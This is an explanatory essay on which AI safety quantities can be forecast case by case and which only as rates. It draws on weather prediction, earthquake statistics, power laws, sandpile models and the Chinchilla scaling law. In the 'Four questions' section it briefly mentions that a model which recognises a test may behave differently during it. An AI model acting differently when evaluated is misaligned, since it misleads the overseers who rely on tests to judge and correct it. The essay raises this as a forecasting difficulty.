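# How predictable AI safety quantities are: weather-like trends and earthquake-like events

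## How weather and earthquakes are forecast

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence (AI) systems from doing serious harm, whether by accident, through misuse, or because a system pursues aims its makers did not intend. Much of the field's planning depends on forecasts. A company about to train a larger model would like to know how capable it will be, whether it could help someone break into a power grid, whether it will deceive the people who test it, and how often it will fail once millions of people use it. Some of these quantities are much easier to forecast than others. Sometimes a forecaster can predict the next value within a margin of error, as a weather service does for tomorrow's temperature, but sometimes the best available forecast is a rate, such as the number of earthquakes of a given size per decade. Which AI safety quantities can forecasters predict case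 by case, and which only as a rate?

A quantity is weather-like if forecasters can predict its individual values a limited time ahead, with known error. Events are earthquake-like if forecasters can estimate how often each size occurs in the long run but cannot predict when the next one will come or how big it will be. The statistician Nate Silver popularized the contrast between the two fields in *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), which treats weather forecasting as a success and earthquake prediction as a series of failures. When applied to AI, both labels are hypotheses that evidence can overturn, and some quantities may fit neither.

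### Weather: known laws and growing errors

Weather forecasting has a great advantage in that its governing physics is not in dispute. *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* (Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet, 2015) traces the method to the turn of the twentieth century, when Cleveland Abbe and Vilhelm Bjerknes proposed using the laws of physics to calculate future weather from the atmosphere's present state. Those laws are the equations of fluid motion on a rotating planet, the conservation of mass, the first law of thermodynamics and the ideal gas law. Nobody can solve the equations exactly, so a computer divides the atmosphere into a grid and calculates how it changes in short time steps. By 2015 the leading centres were doing this at about half a billion points per step. For anything smaller than a grid cell, such as a single thundercloud, the computer uses only an approximate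 formula for its average effect.

The calculation also needs a starting point, but observations of the atmosphere are patchy. Forecasting centres fill the gaps with their previous short-range forecast, then search for the state of the atmosphere that best fits both that forecast and the new observations, given the likely errors in each. This estimate always has small errors, which grow as the forecast runs forward.

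Two nearly identical states of the atmosphere, obeying the same laws, eventually become completely different. Edward Lorenz, the MIT meteorologist who founded chaos theory, reported in *Climatic Predictability* (1975) that small errors doubled every two to four days in the large models of the time. With a doubling time of three days, an error of one degree becomes two degrees after three days, four after six and eight after nine. Growth then slows, and the error levels off when the forecast is no better than a realistic weather map picked at random.

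Lorenz's more important argument was that motions too small for the models to represent limit how far better instruments can extend the horizon. Without such motions, each halving of the starting error would add another three days, indefinitely. Errors in these small motions reach their full size within a fraction of a day and then disturb the larger motions around them. Lorenz estimated that after a day or so they produce large-scale errors of about one degree and one metre per second, which go on to double as if they had been there from the start. Even perfect measurement of the large-scale flow would therefore extend forecasts very little. He concluded that there was "an absolute limit of a few weeks" for day-to-day forecasts. Earlier, in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*, Lorenz (1969) had estimated separate limits for separate scales: about an hour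 for individual cumulus clouds, a few days for ordinary weather systems and a few weeks for the largest patterns. Palmer, Döring and Seregin (2014) argue in *The real butterfly effect* that Lorenz used the term "butterfly effect" to mean this finite barrier, and that popular accounts confuse it with the milder fact that forecasts are sensitive to their starting conditions.

*Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit* traces the two-week limit on weather forecasts to a 1960s computer model of the global atmosphere in which errors doubled every five days. Fuqing Zhang of Penn State University, who led a 2019 study of the question, also put the limit at about two weeks on average. According to Lab Manager's *Predictability Limit*, reliable forecasts for the mid-latitudes reached nine or ten days ahead at the time, and new technology might add four or five more days over the coming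 decades.

Forecasters cannot remove the errors, but they can estimate how much the errors will affect a particular day's forecast. They run the model many times, as an ensemble, from slightly different starting states that are all consistent with the observations, and they often vary the approximate formulas as well. If it rains in a city on Thursday in 35 of 50 runs, the forecast is a 70% chance of rain. The closer together the runs stay, the more confident forecasters can be. They can also check the percentages, because over many 70% forecasts it should rain about 70% of the time.

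That daily checking matters as much as the physics. Bauer and colleagues point out that centres compare every forecast with what happened across the globe, so they know exactly where they fail and can test each proposed improvement. The usual score is the correlation between forecast and actual departures from normal conditions, and a forecast counts as useful while its score is above 60%. By this measure, the skill of forecasts three to ten days ahead has improved by about one day per decade. Bauer and colleagues found that the six-day forecast in 2015 was as accurate as the five-day forecast in 2005. In 2012, forecasters predicted Hurricane Sandy's unusual path eight days ahead.

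Past the forecast horizon, meteorologists, much like seismologists, estimate how often events happen rather than when each one will occur. They can use past records to say how often it rains in Paris in March, but not whether it will rain there on a given day next March. A quantity is therefore weather-like only up to some horizon, which is longer for coarser quantities. Bauer and colleagues put the horizon at one to two weeks for dangerous storms and about a month for large-scale weather patterns. Lorenz also distinguished forecasts that answer a "what if" question, such as how the climate would differ if carbon dioxide doubled. Such a forecast can be right and still be a poor guide to the next century if carbon dioxide levels change in some other way.

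### Machine-learning models and the two-week limit

In the past few years, neural networks have become competitors to physics-based weather models. A neural network is a very large formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters, that a computer tunes until the formula's outputs match a set of examples. GraphCast, a weather network from Google DeepMind, learned from records of global weather since 1979, without being given the equations of physics. It takes in two recent states of the atmosphere, predicts the state six hours later, and then uses its own predictions as input to forecast further ahead. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) notes that networks of this kind beat the best physics-based models on common measures for up to ten days ahead and run ten thousand to a hundred thousand times faster.

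In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) make the boldest case that the limit is too short. For 732 starting times in 2020, they used a computer to gradually adjust the starting state so that GraphCast's forecast would match the weather that followed. Error at ten days fell by 86% on average. In 61 cases adjusted to match 32 days of weather, useful skill lasted 27.5 days and some detectable skill lasted 33.

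These were not forecasts, because the procedure needs the coming month's weather as an input. At most, it shows that some starting states would allow a skillful forecast a month ahead. When Vonich and Hakim fed the same starting states to Pangu-Weather, a different network, the error at four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast, so part of the adjustment was evidently making up for GraphCast's own faults.

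These networks also seem to lack the mechanism behind the limit, which is another reason for caution. Selz and Craig, in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026), started small ensembles with errors ranging from today's level down to a thousandth of it, and measured how long each stayed useful. In a physics-based model, reducing the starting error helped less and less, and forecasts became useless after 12 to 13 days however small the error was. In Pangu-Weather and Aurora, another network, every reduction added the same amount of time, as though the atmosphere had no limit. The gains did level off in some other networks, but because of numerical noise in the computation. In two of them, the noise vanished when the same network ran on a different type of processor. Chen and colleagues found a similar shortcoming in four newer models built to produce ensembles.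 Errors did spread to larger scales over time, but the models struggled to reproduce the fast early growth of the smallest errors.

Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, offer an explanation for both the skill and the gap. The training records are coarse, with widely spaced grid points and hours between snapshots, so they leave out the small, fast motions through which errors grow. A network trained on them learns the average effect of those motions but not their instability. Pangu-Weather comes in four versions with different time steps. The 24-hour version kept useful skill for 9.3 days, while the one-hour version kept it for only 2.0 days but had error growth much closer to the butterfly effect. Some of that drop in skill may come from the number of steps, since the one-hour version runs 24 times for each day of forecast and each run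 adds its own error. But Hassanzadeh and colleagues found the same trade-off between lasting skill and realistic error growth in a toy system of 8 slow and 256 fast variables, including when they kept the time step fixed and changed only which variables they gave the network.

In practice, the forecast horizon is still about two weeks. *Long-Rollout Stability in AI Weather Models* (Lehmann, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026) describes AI weather models as excellent up to 15 days, but in its year-long runs of eight models, some became unstable, lost the seasonal cycle or accumulated too much energy at small scales. Whether the largest weather patterns can in principle be predicted further ahead is a more open question than it was ten years ago. AI models are weak evidence on this question, because a model can forecast well within its horizon and still be a poor guide to where that horizon lies.

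### Earthquakes: prediction and forecast

To seismologists, a prediction names the time, place and magnitude of one earthquake, while a forecast gives the probability of earthquakes in an area over some period. The US Geological Survey (USGS) says that neither it nor any other scientists have ever predicted a major earthquake, and that it does not expect to know how in the foreseeable future. Seismologists broadly understand how earthquakes happen. Plates of the Earth's crust move steadily past each other, the rock along a fault bends, and eventually the fault slips. But seismologists cannot measure the stress and strength of the rock all along a fault many kilometres down, so they have no equivalent of a weather forecaster's observations of current conditions.

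One way to predict earthquakes would be to find precursors, measurable changes that come before an earthquake and could give warning of it. Candidates include swarms of small quakes, radon in well water and restless animals. One famous apparent success was at Haicheng, China, in 1975, when small quakes and odd animal behaviour persuaded many people to sleep outdoors before a destructive earthquake. The next large earthquake in China had no such signs, and thousands died. According to USGS, these candidates fail because most of them often occur without an earthquake following, and most earthquakes have no precursor. The scientific literature contains some 400 reports of possible precursors, none of which has proved reliable.

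Another approach is to look for earthquakes that recur at regular intervals. Parkfield, a village on the San Andreas Fault in central California, had earthquakes of about magnitude 6 in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966. In 1985 the USGS scientists William Bakun and Allan Lindh forecast that the next one would come around 1988, and with 95% confidence before 1993. Scientists installed many instruments in the area. The earthquake came in 2004, eleven years after the forecast window had closed. It was about the right size and in the right place, but the instruments picked up no electromagnetic warning.

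The gaps between the six earthquakes were 24, 20, 21, 12 and 32 years. They average just under 22 years, which does put the next earthquake in 1988. But five gaps that vary this much are too few to justify a window of only a few years. Bakun and Lindh got a narrow window by treating the 1934 earthquake as an early arrival in an otherwise regular series. A standard 95% interval calculated from the five gaps alone runs to about 2010, which would have included the true date but been too wide to be of much use.

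Earthquakes are far more orderly in bulk. In the 1940s Beno Gutenberg and Charles Richter found that the number of earthquakes in a region falls off with magnitude in a very regular way:

log₁₀ N = a − bM

Here N is the number of earthquakes per year of magnitude M or greater, a measures how active the region is, and b is close to 1 almost everywhere. When b is 1, each step up in magnitude makes earthquakes ten times rarer. A region where a is 5 has about ten earthquakes a year of magnitude 4 or more, one a year of magnitude 5 or more, one a decade of magnitude 6 or more and one a century of magnitude 7 or more. A few years of small earthquakes thus give an estimate of how often large ones occur, even if nobody alive has felt one. Each step up in magnitude also multiplies the energy released by about 32, so the rare, largest earthquakes account for most of the total energy. The relation between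 the number of earthquakes and their energy is a power law, meaning that one quantity varies as a fixed power of the other.

The line cannot be extended indefinitely, because an earthquake's magnitude depends on the length of the fault that slips and, according to USGS, no known fault is long enough for magnitude 10. This limit may already affect the figures for California. KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, reports that the state's official forecast model gives one earthquake of about magnitude 6.7 every 6.3 years and a 7% chance of one of magnitude 8 or more in 30 years. That chance is equivalent to about one in 410 years, whereas extending the line from magnitude 6.7 with b equal to 1 would give one in about 126 years. Even in seismology, where the method originated, extrapolating from small events to the very largest can be off by a factor of three.

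Earthquake timing also has one strong regularity. After a large earthquake, the rate of aftershocks decays roughly in inverse proportion to the time elapsed, a rule that the Japanese seismologist Fusakichi Omori published in 1894. Its modern form is n(t) = K / (t + c)^p, where n(t) is the number of aftershocks per day after t days, K and c are constants for the particular sequence, and p is near 1. The tenth day has about a tenth as many aftershocks as the first, and the hundredth day about a hundredth. A larger earthquake is also more likely than usual soon after a small one. In southern California, about 6% of earthquakes of magnitude 3 or more are followed by a larger one within five days and ten kilometres, which is well above the ordinary odds. But an authority that ordered an evacuation after every such earthquake would raise nearly sixteen false alarms for each correct one.

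The San Francisco Bay region shows what a forecast of rates amounts to. USGS's *Earthquake outlook for the San Francisco Bay region 2014–2043* (2016) gives a 72% chance of at least one earthquake of magnitude 6.7 or greater over the 30 years. Suppose that such earthquakes arrive independently and at a constant rate. The probability P of at least one in a given time is then

P = 1 − exp(−rate × time)

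A 72% chance of at least one such earthquake in 30 years means a 28% chance of none, so exp(−rate × 30) = 0.28. Taking the natural logarithm of 0.28 (−1.273) and dividing by −30 gives a rate of about 0.042 per year, or one earthquake every 24 years on average. The chance is about 4% in any single year and less than 0.1% in any single week. An engineer can use these numbers to design a bridge, but nobody can use them to decide whether to cross it on a particular day.

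The constant rate is a simplification. Under a constant rate, a quiet decade would not change the odds for the next 30 years, but The Inertia reports that USGS has since raised its figure to 74.1% because years have passed without a major earthquake. New fault maps and new theories also account for much of the change in the estimates. The agency gave 70% in *Major Quake Likely to Strike Between 2000 and 2030* (1999), 62% in *Is a Powerful Quake Likely to Strike in the Next 30 Years?* (2003) and 63% in 2007, according to *How Likely is a Damaging Earthquake in the Bay Area?*. At a constant rate, all these estimates, including the 74.1%, correspond to average gaps of between 22 and 31 years. There has been very little chance to test the forecasts, because a 30-year probability for one region can be checked only once every 30 years, while a weather service can check its forecast the next morning.

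### Some terms from AI

Developers build a language model much as GraphCast was built, but with text instead of weather data. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts the next piece of it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models with further training. The version of GraphCast that Vonich and Hakim used has 36.7 million parameters, while large language models have many billions. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to adjust the parameters. Training loss is the model's average error in predicting the next piece of text, and it falls as training proceeds. A checkpoint is a copy of the parameters saved during training, which lets researchers see later when a behaviour first appeared. After the main training, developers often add fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples chosen for some purpose.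 They also often use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which developers use to compare models.

### Four questions for every quantity

The same four questions apply to each AI quantity, whether it is a training loss or the date of a first serious accident.

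1. Does a curve fitted to the past predict points it has not seen, and how far ahead? A good fit to old data counts for little, as Parkfield showed. The test is a forecast that someone wrote down beforehand, with an error that others could check afterwards. In AI the distance ahead may be a multiple of training compute as well as a number of months, and a forecast of that sort resembles Lorenz's "what if" climate question: it holds only if someone does spend the compute.

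2. Do the sizes of events have a typical scale? Daily temperatures in a city cluster around a seasonal average, so a few years of records show most of what can happen. Earthquakes have no typical size, and a quiet record is weak evidence about the worst case.

3. Are there usable precursors? A usable one comes early enough to act on, comes before most of the events in question, and seldom comes without one. Foreshocks fail on the last two counts.

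4. Does measuring the thing change it? A barometer has no effect on a storm, and a fault does not hold still for a seismometer. AI is less obliging. A model that recognises a test may behave differently during it, developers may train towards a benchmark until its scores stop meaning what they used to, and a company that reads an alarming forecast may change its plans. Neither meteorology nor seismology has had to deal with much of this, so neither has a method to lend.

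## Heavy tails and self-organized criticality

For events with no typical size, how much a quiet record reveals about the worst case depends mostly on one number. Suppose that event sizes above some minimum, xmin, follow a power law. The probability that an event X is larger than a given size x is then

P(X > x) = (x / xmin)^(−α)

where α is the tail exponent. If α is 1.5, about 3.2% of events exceed ten times the minimum and 0.1% exceed a hundred times. Each tenfold step up in size makes events about 32 times rarer, wherever on the scale the step begins. Many papers quote the exponent of the probability density instead, which is α + 1. The figures below are tail exponents unless marked otherwise.

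### What the tail exponent does

A smaller α means a heavier tail. The mean is α/(α − 1) times xmin if α is above 1, and infinite if α is 1 or below. The variance, the usual measure of spread, is infinite if α is 2 or below. Any sample of real measurements has a finite average, even when the mean of the distribution is infinite. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* explains that in this case one sample's average is no guide to the next sample's. The average may be fairly small in most samples, but it must be enormous in a few.

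| Tail exponent α | Mean | Variance | Share of the total from the largest 1% of events | Growth of the largest event when the sample grows 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | finite | finite | 5% | 5 times |
| 2 | finite | infinite | 10% | 10 times |
| 1.5 | finite | infinite | 22% | 22 times |
| 1.1 | finite | infinite | 66% | 66 times |
| 0.67 | infinite | infinite | depends on the cut-off | about 1,000 times |

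The last two columns come from two formulas. The largest fraction p of events carries p^((α−1)/α) of the total, and the largest of n events grows as n^(1/α). With α at 1.5, the largest 1% of events carry 0.01^(1/3) = 0.215 of the total, and a hundredfold increase in the number of events makes the largest one 100^(2/3) = 21.5 times larger. Someone who has seen a hundred such events should therefore expect the worst of the next ten thousand to be about 22 times larger than the worst so far. By comparison, the tallest of 10,000 men is only about 5% taller than the tallest of 100. Averages also improve slowly. A hundredfold increase in data normally cuts the error in an average by a factor of ten, but here only by a factor of about 4.6.

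Earthquakes have an even heavier tail. An earthquake's energy E grows with its magnitude M as 10^(1.5M), and when the Gutenberg-Richter b-value is 1, the number of earthquakes falls as 10^(−M). The number therefore falls with energy as E^(−1/1.5), a tail exponent of about 0.67. Sornette (2009), in *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises*, gives the same exponent for California, using a measure roughly proportional to energy.

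With an exponent below 1, the average energy would be infinite if nothing cut off the tail. Faults have a limited length, which limits the energy an earthquake can release, and the average grows as the cube root of that maximum. If the largest possible earthquake were one magnitude bigger, the average energy per earthquake would be about 3.2 times as high, although nearly all earthquakes would be the same. Earthquakes within one magnitude of the maximum carry about 68% of the total energy. The average therefore depends mainly on the largest earthquakes, for which seismologists have the least data.

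### The sandpile

In 1987 the physicists Per Bak, Chao Tang and Kurt Wiesenfeld described a toy model that produces events of all sizes without anyone tuning it to do so. It is a grid of squares, each holding some grains of sand, and Kumar, Chhimpa and Yadav (2026), in *Scaling features in the Olami-Feder-Christensen model*, give its rules:

1. Add one grain to a square picked at random.
2. If a square now holds four or more grains, it topples. It loses four grains, and each of its four neighbours gains one. At the edge of the grid, grains with no neighbour to go to are lost.
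3. Keep toppling until every square holds fewer than four grains, then add the next grain.

Here is one round on a grid of nine squares, with the new grain landing in the centre:

```
start     add grain   centre      top and left   corner
                      topples     topple         topples

2 3 1     2 3 1       2 4 1       4 0 2          0 1 2
3 3 2     3 4 2       4 0 3       0 2 3          1 2 3
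1 2 3     1 2 3       1 3 3       2 3 3          2 3 3
```

This avalanche has size four because four squares toppled once each. Dropping the same grain on the top-middle or left-middle square would also have caused four topplings, but dropping it on the bottom-right corner would have caused only one, and dropping it on any of the other five squares would have caused none. Every push is the same size, so the size of the avalanche depends only on the arrangement of the pile and where the grain lands.

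On a large grid, the pile regulates its own steepness. While it holds few grains, avalanches die out quickly and sand builds up. Once it holds too many, avalanches reach the edge and carry sand away. The pile settles at the boundary between these two conditions, where an avalanche can be any size up to the limit set by the grid. This boundary is a phase transition, an abrupt change in a system's behaviour as some condition changes gradually. Most systems sit exactly at a phase transition only if someone adjusts them carefully, for example by holding water at its boiling point. In self-organized criticality, a system reaches the transition without such adjustment. Watkins, Pruessner and colleagues (2015), in *25 Years of Self-Organized Criticality*, add that such systems build up slowly and release quickly, as a fault gathers stress for decades and slips in seconds.

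### An earthquake model and finite-size scaling

In 1992 Zeev Olami, Hans Jacob Feder and Kim Christensen adapted the idea to earthquakes. Each square of their grid starts with a random amount of stress below 1. The computer slowly raises the stress on all squares equally until the most stressed one reaches 1. That square drops to zero and passes a fixed share of its stress to each of its four neighbours, which may push some of them over the threshold and start a cascade. When the cascade ends, the computer starts raising the stress again.

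If a slipping square passes a share of 0.25 of its stress to each of its four neighbours, stress is lost only at the edges. If the share is 0.21, which Kumar and colleagues call the physically relevant case, 16% of the stress disappears each time a square slips. The model still produces something like the Gutenberg-Richter law, with a tail exponent of about 0.8 for the number of slips. But the exponent changes with the share, whereas the exponents of familiar critical systems do not depend on such details.

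Physicists have a test for whether a system is truly critical or only close to it, called finite-size scaling. At a critical point, nothing but the size of the system limits the size of an avalanche. In a grid with side L, the cut-off should grow as L^D for some fixed D, and the probability of an avalanche of size S should have the form

P(S, L) = S^(−τ) × F(S / L^D)

Here τ is the density exponent (α + 1), and F is a function that is roughly constant for small avalanches and drops towards zero near the cut-off. Researchers simulate grids of several sizes, rescale the results using this formula and check whether the curves coincide. If the system is only nearly critical, the cut-off stops growing once the grid is large enough.

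The Manna model passes this test. It is a variant of the sandpile in which a square topples once it holds two grains and passes each one to a random neighbour. Its D is about 2.75, so doubling the side of the grid makes the largest avalanches about 6.7 times bigger. The earthquake model fails the test when stress is lost as it spreads, but Kumar and colleagues note that the original sandpile also fails, so failure is inconclusive.

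Other evidence against the earthquake model is harder to dismiss. Wissel and Drossel, in *The Olami-Feder-Christensen earthquake model in one dimension*, call the model "supposedly" critical and note that small changes to its rules, such as joining opposite edges of the grid so that it has no boundary, destroy the power laws. Even the precision of the computer's arithmetic strongly affects the results. *Random Neighbor Theory of the Olami-Feder-Christensen Earthquake Model* solves a version in which stress goes to random squares instead of adjacent ones, and finds a power law only when no stress is lost. As the losses shrink towards zero, the average earthquake size grows very fast, so a simulation could easily look critical when it isn't. *Self-Organized Criticality and Universality in a Nonconservative Earthquake Model* describes the same worry about the original version, whose size distribution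 may always have a cut-off at a length too large for anyone to have seen yet.

The best-known model linking self-organized criticality to earthquakes may not be critical, and it also differs from real earthquakes in at least one respect. Kumar and colleagues found that, at a share of 0.21, the size of an avalanche in the model rises in proportion to the area it covers, while for real earthquakes the relation is nonlinear.

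### How to test for a power law

Finite-size scaling needs systems of several sizes, but there is only one Earth. Researchers studying real data usually have only a list of events. The traditional test for a power law is to plot size against frequency on logarithmic axes and look for a straight line. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007) showed in *Power-law distributions in empirical data* that this test is unreliable. They drew 100 values each from a power law, a log-normal distribution (in which the logarithm of the size follows a bell curve) and an exponential distribution, and all three plots looked roughly straight.

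Fitting a line to the plot can also give a badly wrong exponent. When Clauset and colleagues generated 10,000 values with a true tail exponent of 1.5, a line fitted to the histogram gave 0.39, which would wrongly imply an infinite mean. They recommend maximum likelihood, which means choosing the exponent that makes the observed data most probable. For a power law this has a simple formula:

α = n / [ln(x₁/xmin) + ln(x₂/xmin) + … + ln(xₙ/xmin)]

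On the same 10,000 values it gave 1.50. The standard error is about α/√n, so with 25 events and an estimated α of 1.5, it is 0.3. The 95% range is then about 0.9 to 2.1, which is too wide to show whether the mean is finite. Clauset and colleagues suggest using at least 50 events to estimate the exponent reliably. In their most demanding tests, locating xmin well required about 1,000 events in the tail.

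Any data set has a best-fitting power law, even if the fit is poor. To judge the fit, Clauset and colleagues measure the largest gap between the data and the fitted curve. They then generate thousands of artificial data sets from the fitted power law and measure the gap for each in the same way. They reject the power law if no more than 10% of the artificial sets fit as badly as the real one. Otherwise, they compare it with rival distributions by calculating how probable the data are under each.

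They applied this procedure to 24 data sets that other researchers had thought might follow power laws. Seventeen passed the first test, but only the frequency of words in *Moby Dick* fitted a power law very well with no plausible alternative. They could rule out the log-normal for only one of the 24 sets. The sizes of wars, terrorist attacks and electrical blackouts all fitted both a power law and a log-normal. Even the 19,302 California earthquakes fitted a power law only with a cut-off at the top.

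The choice between a power law and a log-normal matters most for events larger than any on record. Suppose a power law with α = 1 and a log-normal both put one event in ten above 10 and one in a hundred above 100. Events above 1,000 are nearly three times as common under the power law as under the log-normal, and events above 10,000 are about twenty times as common. The power law also has an infinite mean, unlike the log-normal. A few hundred events would not be enough to tell the two distributions apart.

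This is why convincing evidence for a power law requires many events spanning several orders of magnitude. With α at 1.5, only about one event in 32,000 is at least a thousand times the minimum size, so covering three orders of magnitude takes tens of thousands of events. For many practical purposes, it is enough to know that the tail is heavy. Clauset and colleagues give the example of network engineers planning for overload, who may not care about the tail's exact form. The exact form matters more to anyone who wants to extrapolate or identify the mechanism behind the events.

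Even a genuine power law is not enough to identify the mechanism that produced it. For example, if things start at size 1 and each hour have an even chance of doubling or stopping for good, half reach size 2, a quarter reach size 4 and an eighth reach size 8, which is a power law with α at 1. This process involves no slow build-up, threshold or chain reaction between neighbours. The usual explanation for the power law in city sizes is a related process, in which cities grow in proportion to their size.

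Watkins and colleagues say it has long been known that self-organized criticality does not cause all power laws, although many readers of Bak's work thought it did. They defend the narrower claim that some natural systems tune themselves to a phase transition. In 2015 they wrote that there was no unambiguous evidence of this outside computer simulations, though research was getting closer. If someone found a power law in AI incidents, it would be a reason to look for cascades but not evidence of them.

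### Does criticality rule out prediction?

In *Earthquakes Cannot Be Predicted* (1997), Geller, Jackson and colleagues used self-organized criticality to argue that large earthquakes are unpredictable. Large earthquakes would be predictable, they argued, only if they were unusual events that came from particular physical states. But if the Earth is in a critical state, any small earthquake has some chance of growing into a large one. Whether it does depends on fine details of the rock throughout a large volume, which nobody can measure. They cited the power law as evidence for criticality.

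They also had evidence that did not rely on the theory. Researchers had claimed thousands of precursors, but generally only after the earthquake. When a group of prediction researchers set basic standards, such as detection at more than one station, and asked for nominations, they received 31, none of which fully met the standards. Kagan (1997), in *Are Earthquakes Predictable?*, concluded that random noise could explain the reported cases. In an opinion piece reprinted by the Seismological Society of America (1997), Geller suggested that a useful prediction would need a 50% chance of being right to within a day, about 50 kilometres and half a magnitude, which nothing had come close to achieving.

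Critics replied that Geller and colleagues were on "shaky ground" and that research into how faults prepare to rupture should go on. Jackson and Kagan (1997) defended the original article in *Response*, part of the same exchange. The record since then supports Geller and colleagues on earthquakes, as nobody has yet predicted a major one. The theoretical argument is weaker because it infers criticality from a power law, which is not sufficient evidence, and assumes that large events in a critical system have no warning signs.

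Didier Sornette, a physicist who studies financial crises, disputes the second assumption. Sornette accepts that if all events come from one power law, a great earthquake is just a small one that did not stop. But some extreme events, which Sornette calls "dragon-kings", are larger than the power law for the rest would suggest and have a different mechanism. *Prediction* (2010) presents the idea as a direct answer to the "black swan" view, in which the largest events arrive at random and without warning. Sornette says that dragon-kings often occur near a phase transition, and that there can be detectable signs as the transition approaches.

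Some of the examples are better than others. When a material under constant load cracks, the small cracks follow a power law, but the final break releases many times more energy than any of them. The mechanism is clear, since a crack that grows past a certain point speeds up its own growth. Paris is a weaker example. It is several times larger than the power law for French cities would suggest, but in a power law with α at 1, which is about right for cities, the largest value is at least five times the second largest one time in five by chance alone.

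Financial crashes are Sornette's main case. The Nasdaq share index falls by 10% in a day about once every four years, or on roughly one trading day in a thousand. If daily losses were independent, three such days in a row would happen about once in four million years, but markets have had many crashes of that size. Measuring whole runs of losses therefore reveals a risk that isn't visible in daily figures. It shows that losses on successive days are linked, but not that anyone can predict when a run will start. *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) reports successful warnings before the 2006 peak in US house prices and before major falls in Chinese shares. Such successes are hard to judge without a count of false alarms, the same problem that Geller and colleagues found with earthquake precursors.

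For earthquakes, dragon-kings would be the "characteristic" earthquakes that supposedly recur on a particular fault, as at Parkfield. But in the overall statistics, Clauset and colleagues and Geller and colleagues both found fewer of the very largest earthquakes than a pure power law would give, the opposite of what dragon-kings would produce.

Sandpile models, which are critical by design, pose a more serious problem for the argument from criticality. In *Beyond global density in a stochastic sandpile*, Orzechowski, Sienkiewicz and Fronczak (2026) dropped a billion grains on each of three sizes of Manna sandpile and tried to predict extreme avalanches just before they happened. Given one state that came just before an extreme avalanche and one that did not, picking the pile with more grains was right 95% to 97% of the time. The arrangement of the grains also helped. Among piles with the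 same number of grains, those with more sand in the centre than at the edges were more likely to have an extreme avalanche. Orzechowski and colleagues suggest that this is because an avalanche in the middle can travel further before it reaches the edge.

On the largest grid, a simple rule using both measures had a combined error of 5.9%, which is the share of extreme avalanches it missed plus the share of quiet moments when it raised an alarm. A neural network given the state of every square did no better. But extreme avalanches occurred only about once per 382,000 grains. If the error was split evenly, the rule would catch 97% of them but raise about 11,000 false alarms for each extreme avalanche. After an alarm, the chance that the next grain sets one off would be about one in 12,000, up from one in 382,000. Seismologists would still call this a forecast rather than a prediction, although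 a forecast that changes with conditions is much more useful than a fixed long-run rate.

The result may also not carry over to other systems. Orzechowski and colleagues did not test the original sandpile, and earlier work had found that its large avalanches seem unpredictable on very large grids. Shah (2025), in *Prediction of Large Events in Directed Sandpiles*, studied a sandpile in which grains only move downhill. The amount of extra sand helps somewhat in predicting large avalanches on small grids, but not in the limit of very large ones. Another method still works in that limit. A large avalanche drains the sand from its path, so another is unlikely to follow soon in the same place, and the alarm can be switched off for a while. This works only when watching one part of the pile. Over the whole pile, avalanches in unrelated places obscure the pattern, and the advantage over guessing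 shrinks to about one percentage point.

Experiments with real piles of beads suggest that whether large avalanches can be predicted depends on what the observer can measure. In *Avalanche prediction in Self-organized systems* (2008), avalanche sizes followed a power law and the timing of past large avalanches did not help predict the next one, yet the internal structure of the pile changed detectably beforehand. *Scale Invariant Avalanches* (2011) reports that a very simple rule, based on the disorder of the beads, predicted large avalanches with up to 62% success and the very largest with up to 64%. Seismologists have good records of past earthquakes but cannot see the state of the fault. AI developers can read every parameter of a model and every number it computes, so a heavy tail in AI failures would not by itself rule out warning signs. In a sandpile it is enough to count the grains,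 but AI developers would have to find out which of those billions of numbers to watch.

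## Training loss and other quantities that follow smooth curves

Developers watch a language model's loss more closely than any other number during training, and it is also the one they forecast best. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss there is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that came next, so a probability of 50% means a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 1% means a loss of 4.6. Training loss is the average of these losses over a huge number of tokens.

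An average like this is easy to measure precisely. If the loss on single tokens has a standard deviation of 3, the average over ten million tokens has a standard error of 3/√10,000,000, or about 0.001. The true error is somewhat larger because nearby tokens are related. The logarithm also limits how much any one token can affect the average. Even a token that the model gave a one-in-a-million chance has a loss of only 13.8, a few times the average. By comparison, one earthquake can release more energy than all the others in a catalogue combined.

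Researchers found by experiment that the loss falls along a simple curve as models grow. Measuring the loss precisely does not explain why, and theorists have offered several competing explanations.

### The Chinchilla formula

The best-known version of the curve comes from the AI company DeepMind. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and fitted a scaling law to their final losses:

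L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. E is a floor, the loss of a perfect predictor, which is above zero because nobody can know exactly what a writer will put next. The second term is the penalty for having a model of limited size, and the third is the penalty for having limited data. (This α is unrelated to the tail exponent of the previous section.)

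Hoffmann and colleagues then trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Their published values give it a loss of about 1.94:

```
floor                                                   1.690
model size   406.4 / (7 × 10^10)^0.34   = 406.4 / 4,868 = 0.083
data         410.7 / (1.4 × 10^12)^0.28 = 410.7 / 2,517 = 0.163
total                                                   1.94
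```

A model with this loss is about as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing between seven equally likely tokens, since e^1.94 is about 7.

The published values were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours of a published chart and refitted the formula. The new fit has a floor of 1.82 and a data exponent of 0.37 instead of 0.28, which puts Chinchilla's loss at 1.97. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding the exponents for publication had made the errors worse.

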